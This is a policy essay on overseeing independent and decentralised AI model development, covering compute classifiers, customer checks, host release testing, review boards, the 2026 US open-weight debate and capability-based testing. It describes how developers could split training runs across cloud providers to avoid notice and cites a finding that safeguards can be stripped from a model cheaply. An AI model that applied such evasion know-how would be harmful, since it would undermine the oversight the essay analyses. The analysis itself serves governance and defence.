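Software could help fill the gap. In tests, classifiers distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a company runs 10,000 large jobs, 500 of them AI training, and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind. The classifier would correctly flag 475 training jobs and wrongly flag 475 others. Even a correct flag shows only that someone is training a model, which is rarely a reason for concern. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers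 who disguise their work.

A cloud company could confirm who the crowdfunded campaign's organisers were and notice that they had used about 12,500 GPU-hours. It couldn't do either for the home hobbyist, who wouldn't be a customer.

A meter built into the chip could in principle cover privately owned computers. One design would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip, taking up less than 1% of its area, and each would use up an allowance as the chip worked. No functional prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment, so a project started now would probably take until 2032 or later. Gaming GPUs sold before then would have no meter. Putting one in every home computer would also be a serious intrusion for a small benefit, since few hobbyists do anything dangerous.

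Ansari also points out that existing compute rules in the EU, the UK and the US have all relied on developers to report their own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Customer checks by AI companies

A company that sells AI agents could do much more to oversee someone who uses them. It has the user's instructions, the code and the results, so it could pause a suspicious task and ask the user for identification or an explanation.

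It's harder to say what should make the company suspicious. A request to attack a hospital's network is fairly easy to recognise, but a search for cheaper training methods looks like ordinary research and usually is. The danger depends on what other people later do with the method.

Reading a researcher's requests is also far more intrusive than counting GPU-hours, and the company may be competing with the researcher, in which case it could refuse the work and call the refusal a safety decision. A fair system would probably use automated screening for a short, published list of dangers, send only flagged requests to a person, and allow an appeal to someone outside the company. These limits would protect legitimate users, but they would also usually let through a broad search for better training methods.

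A determined user could switch to an open-weight agent on rented GPUs. Such agents trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the check would be most useful against people who need the newest capabilities or don't want the trouble of switching.

### Splitting a run to avoid notice

Customer checks become weaker when someone divides the work among several cloud companies. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "compute structuring", which resembles splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. If 20 cloud companies each hosted an equal share of a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, each would see only a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The law would still count the whole run, so the developer would have the same duty, but it would be easier to hide.

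Training a model on GPUs in different places used to be impractical because they couldn't exchange data fast enough. Newer methods often cut the communication by a factor of 500. Cloud companies might notice machines regularly exchanging large files with the same outside addresses, but they would have to compare records. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only every 38 minutes, and someone trying to avoid detection could delay or vary the exchanges. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

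Covenant-72B's work was spread across at least 70 peers, even though nobody was hiding it. Together they contributed about 250,000 GPU-hours of accepted work, an average of at most 3,600 hours each. A start-up with eight GPUs uses that much in 19 days. A check limited to very large customers would miss most of these contributors, and one broad enough to include them would also cover many ordinary businesses.

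Cloud companies could share information about suspected splitting, as S. 3741 would require of DNA suppliers, though their customers might reasonably object to rivals or officials seeing what they rent. This would mainly help catch secret runs, because a permissionless run has to advertise for contributors and a regulator can find it with a web search.

### The missing off-switch

An authority that finds a dangerous run also needs a way to stop it. Running a large open-weight model for many users still takes expensive equipment, usually in data centres, which gives the authority someone to contact. Kryś and colleagues worry about a network with no company or server in charge, in which computers coordinate directly with one another. If some left, the others would reorganise and continue.

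They use "decentralised" to mean training on community-supplied computers without a central coordinator, and accept that nobody had fully achieved this by 2025. The leading runs of 2026 didn't achieve it either. Pluralis, for example, could have stopped its run by turning off its own machines. The table shows who could have interfered with Covenant-72B.

| Checkpoint | Information available | Likely effect of a refusal |
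|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | The plan, the data and the software | Ends the run, unless others take it over |
| Whoever ran the validator | Every update and its score | Halts selection and rewards until someone replaces it |
| GPU suppliers | One renter's identity and usage | Removes one contributor |
| Cloudflare | Account details and file transfers | Interrupts the run until peers move their files |
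| Hugging Face | The finished model | Makes the model harder to find |

Of these, only Covenant AI could have assessed the whole project before it began. Making organisers responsible would therefore work for runs like this one, and would be simpler than investigating dozens of GPU owners. If a future run had no organiser, file storage and model hosting might be the only useful places for oversight.

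Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall. It could spread power more widely, and people might contribute private data they would never give to an AI company. If decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and defences improve, they think governments may not need to intervene. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, since those companies can adopt any useful new method themselves.

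### Release checks by model hosts

The first practical point to check a home hobbyist's work is when they upload a new model. Hugging Face could run automated tests on the model and delay public downloads until it passed.

Testing all of the site's roughly three million public models would be wasteful. It would make more sense to test only those built from a model with known hacking or biology skills. If an adequate test cost $50 (an invented figure), testing all of the roughly 170,000 models built from Qwen would cost $8.5 million. Testing only those built from the most capable 5% of Qwen versions would cost about $425,000, assuming people build on each version equally often. Choosing models by number of downloads wouldn't work, because an attacker needs only one copy. Uploaders could also lie about which model they started from, so the host would have to check some of their claims.

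A host can restrict access to a model instead of publishing it openly or refusing to host it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, with each model's level based on a rigorous risk assessment. At one level, the host might share the parameters only with people whose identity and purpose it had verified. That would preserve some safety research on powerful models, but one dishonest user could leak a copy. It could also shut out independent researchers, who have no university to vouch for them, unless the host accepted other evidence such as past work or references.

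The same check would apply when results from the crowdfunded model and the permissionless run were published. It would do little about the agent user, who could post a training method on any website.

Uploaders refused by one platform can go elsewhere, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting more open AI. A refusal would still make a model harder to find, as Civitai's ban did for models of real people. That would help limit casual misuse but would barely slow down a skilled attacker who knew what to look for.

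### Volunteer reviewers and paid boards

A review service could work like the one in which biosafety officers answered DIY biologists' questions. A developer would describe a planned model or release, and a volunteer with relevant experience would reply within a few days. Connor Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2 after discussing it with others, which suggests that a conversation can change a developer's mind.

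The unilateralist's curse gives another reason to seek a second opinion. Suppose 100 people each have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a model. If each first asks a reviewer who independently makes the same mistake 5% of the time, and holds back if the reviewer objects, each person's chance of a wrong release falls to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one wrong release falls from over 99% to 22%. But if only half of them ask, the chance of at least one is still 93%. Voluntary review could therefore greatly improve the decisions of people who use it but do little to reduce the overall risk.

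Any of the four test projects could use the service, but none would have to. The crowdfunded campaign is the most likely to use it, because a crowdfunding site could make review a condition of payment. The service would also need money for insurance, since the biologists' version closed because of the cost of liability cover.

Paid ethics boards have more time for difficult cases. But uBiome's review took months, and American boards for human research aren't supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. An AI board would need a broader scope and a faster process, closer to the low-cost "mini-IRB" that uBiome's founders suggested. A $2,000 review would take 4% of the crowdfunded campaign's budget but could cost more than the home hobbyist's whole project. Developers who paid for their own review might choose the most lenient board. A funder or host could prevent this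 by choosing and paying the board itself.

### The American debate over open-weight models

In 2026 American officials considered the much broader approach of restricting some open-weight models themselves. They were mainly concerned about Chinese models, but independent developers had a lot at stake because many of them start from models like Qwen.

According to CEPA, a think tank, the proposals for a ban rested on claims that Chinese companies had built their models on stolen American technology and that the models threatened national security. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. For a small hosting company, that would have been close to a ban. The Commerce Department also considered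 using the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have effectively barred American access without a licence.

The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. That month, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that secretly copied American models on an industrial scale.

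The technology industry mostly opposed restrictions. Twenty-five companies and other organisations argued in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, that open models lower prices, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, but conceded that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Google and OpenAI signed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Many signatories make money from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

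Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the biggest firms from competitors. Brookings, a think tank, said the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI was policies that held back domestic open-weight models.

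Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, also opposed a ban in a statement the company published. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without affecting criminals. He rejected the letter's view that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. He worries most about biology, because he thinks a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years. His argument about criminals is convincing. His argument about biology is plausible but depends on models being able to replace a lot of hands-on skill.

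On 4 August, government officials showed companies the framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models. The framework also stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release. However, officials told companies that they might extend it to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

By 18 November officials had still not restricted Chinese AI companies. They were discussing a milder rule that would make businesses such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

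A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China gives the best evidence for concern. It found that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese models wouldn't have stopped the attacker from using that tool.

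A ban could also move development abroad. Just Security argues that controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people on every continent are adapting models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. That argument is more persuasive for chips, which a company needs before it can train a model, than for files that people have already downloaded. China might restrict supply anyway. The House investigation cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, which would leave hobbyists with older ones to modify.

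### Duties based on what a model can do

Amodei instead proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before their release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Government institutes or approved private testers could run the tests.

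A rule like this would avoid the main loopholes in existing rules. A developer couldn't escape it by refusing public money, and it would still cover a small model that had learned from a much larger one, if the small model scored highly enough.

Nobody knows whether a model is above the line until someone tests it. One solution would be to presume that a modified version is as capable as the original. If Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were above the line, a hobbyist's modified version would be presumed above it too, unless a test showed otherwise. New models trained with little compute could get a quick automated test first. Models above the line would need a harder test in which testers fine-tune them for misuse, because users could do the same. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss.

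The crowdfunded coding model would probably be exempt, which seems right given its size. The home hobbyist would need a test before uploading a version of a powerful model. Covenant-72B would probably have passed the test easily, since it is roughly as capable as models from 2023, but the organiser of a stronger run would have to arrange testing. The agent user who publishes only a method would have no model to test.

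A full test could cost far more than a hobby project, so small developers would need a public laboratory or the original model's developer to pay for it. Otherwise, individuals could give up while large companies complied easily. The threshold should also be public. Nolan (2026) reports critics' concern that Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start by keeping its testing framework private.

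Testing in only one country would have limited value, because a developer elsewhere could publish the same model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. That hope is reasonable, but governments that hack each other have less reason to agree on tests for hacking ability.

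### Would the First Amendment allow it?

A legal duty to test or license models would face a free-speech challenge in the United States. An article in Lawfare argues that large language models have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas a model's parameters mainly serve as instructions for a machine.

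Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Film licensing offers a precedent. In 1965 the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and give film-makers prompt access to a court. An AI regulator could follow similar rules, with published criteria and a short deadline. Such rules would be sensible even if courts decided that weights aren't speech, since a small developer could otherwise wait months for an answer.

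Rules that only require disclosure could also face First Amendment challenges. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case. The First Amendment restricts the government, so Kickstarter or Hugging Face can generally set their own conditions, provided officials haven't coerced them.

### Protecting people who report problems

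Some problems are visible only to people inside a project. A law could forbid retaliation against those who report a serious danger in good faith and let them report confidentially to a body such as a national AI safety institute. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers, but independent projects often have no employees. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers volunteers and self-employed people who learn of a breach through their work.

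People in independent projects may need a different kind of protection than employees do. They have no job to lose, but they could lose unpaid token rewards or be sued for revealing confidential information. The law could also protect people who test a model for dangerous behaviour without the developer's permission.

This would help most with the permissionless run. Each of Covenant-72B's peers had a complete copy of the model after every round, so any of them could have tested it during training. Pluralis's contributors each held only one stage of their model, so testing it would have been much harder. A member of the crowdfunded team might also notice a problem. The home hobbyist works alone, and only the AI company's staff could report the agent user, which would mean disclosing a customer's private work. A law should therefore limit such reports to serious dangers and require reasonable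 grounds, or people could use them to harass competitors.

### How the options compare

The table shows how each option would apply to the test projects.

| Option | Crowdfunded campaign | Home hobbyist | Permissionless run | Agent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders' conditions | Good, before payment | None | Only through the organiser's investors | None |
| Customer checks | Identity and GPU-hours | None | Each supplier knows about its own customers | Good for obvious misuse, poor for new methods |
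| Hosts' release checks | At upload | At upload | At upload | Little effect on a published method |
| Volunteer or paid review | Good if the site requires it | If the hobbyist asks | If the organiser asks | If the user asks |
| Capability-based duties | Probably exempt | Before release, if the original model is covered | The organiser's duty, if the model is capable enough | None for a method |
| Protection for reporters | Team members | Almost nobody to protect | Contributors who test the model | AI company staff |

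Crowdfunded campaigns are the easiest to oversee, but they are probably among the least dangerous. A home hobbyist could do more harm for less money, and the useful checks all come when the hobbyist releases the model. If the hobbyist never uploads it and uses it to attack someone, none of these options would give any warning, and the police would have to investigate the attack like any other.
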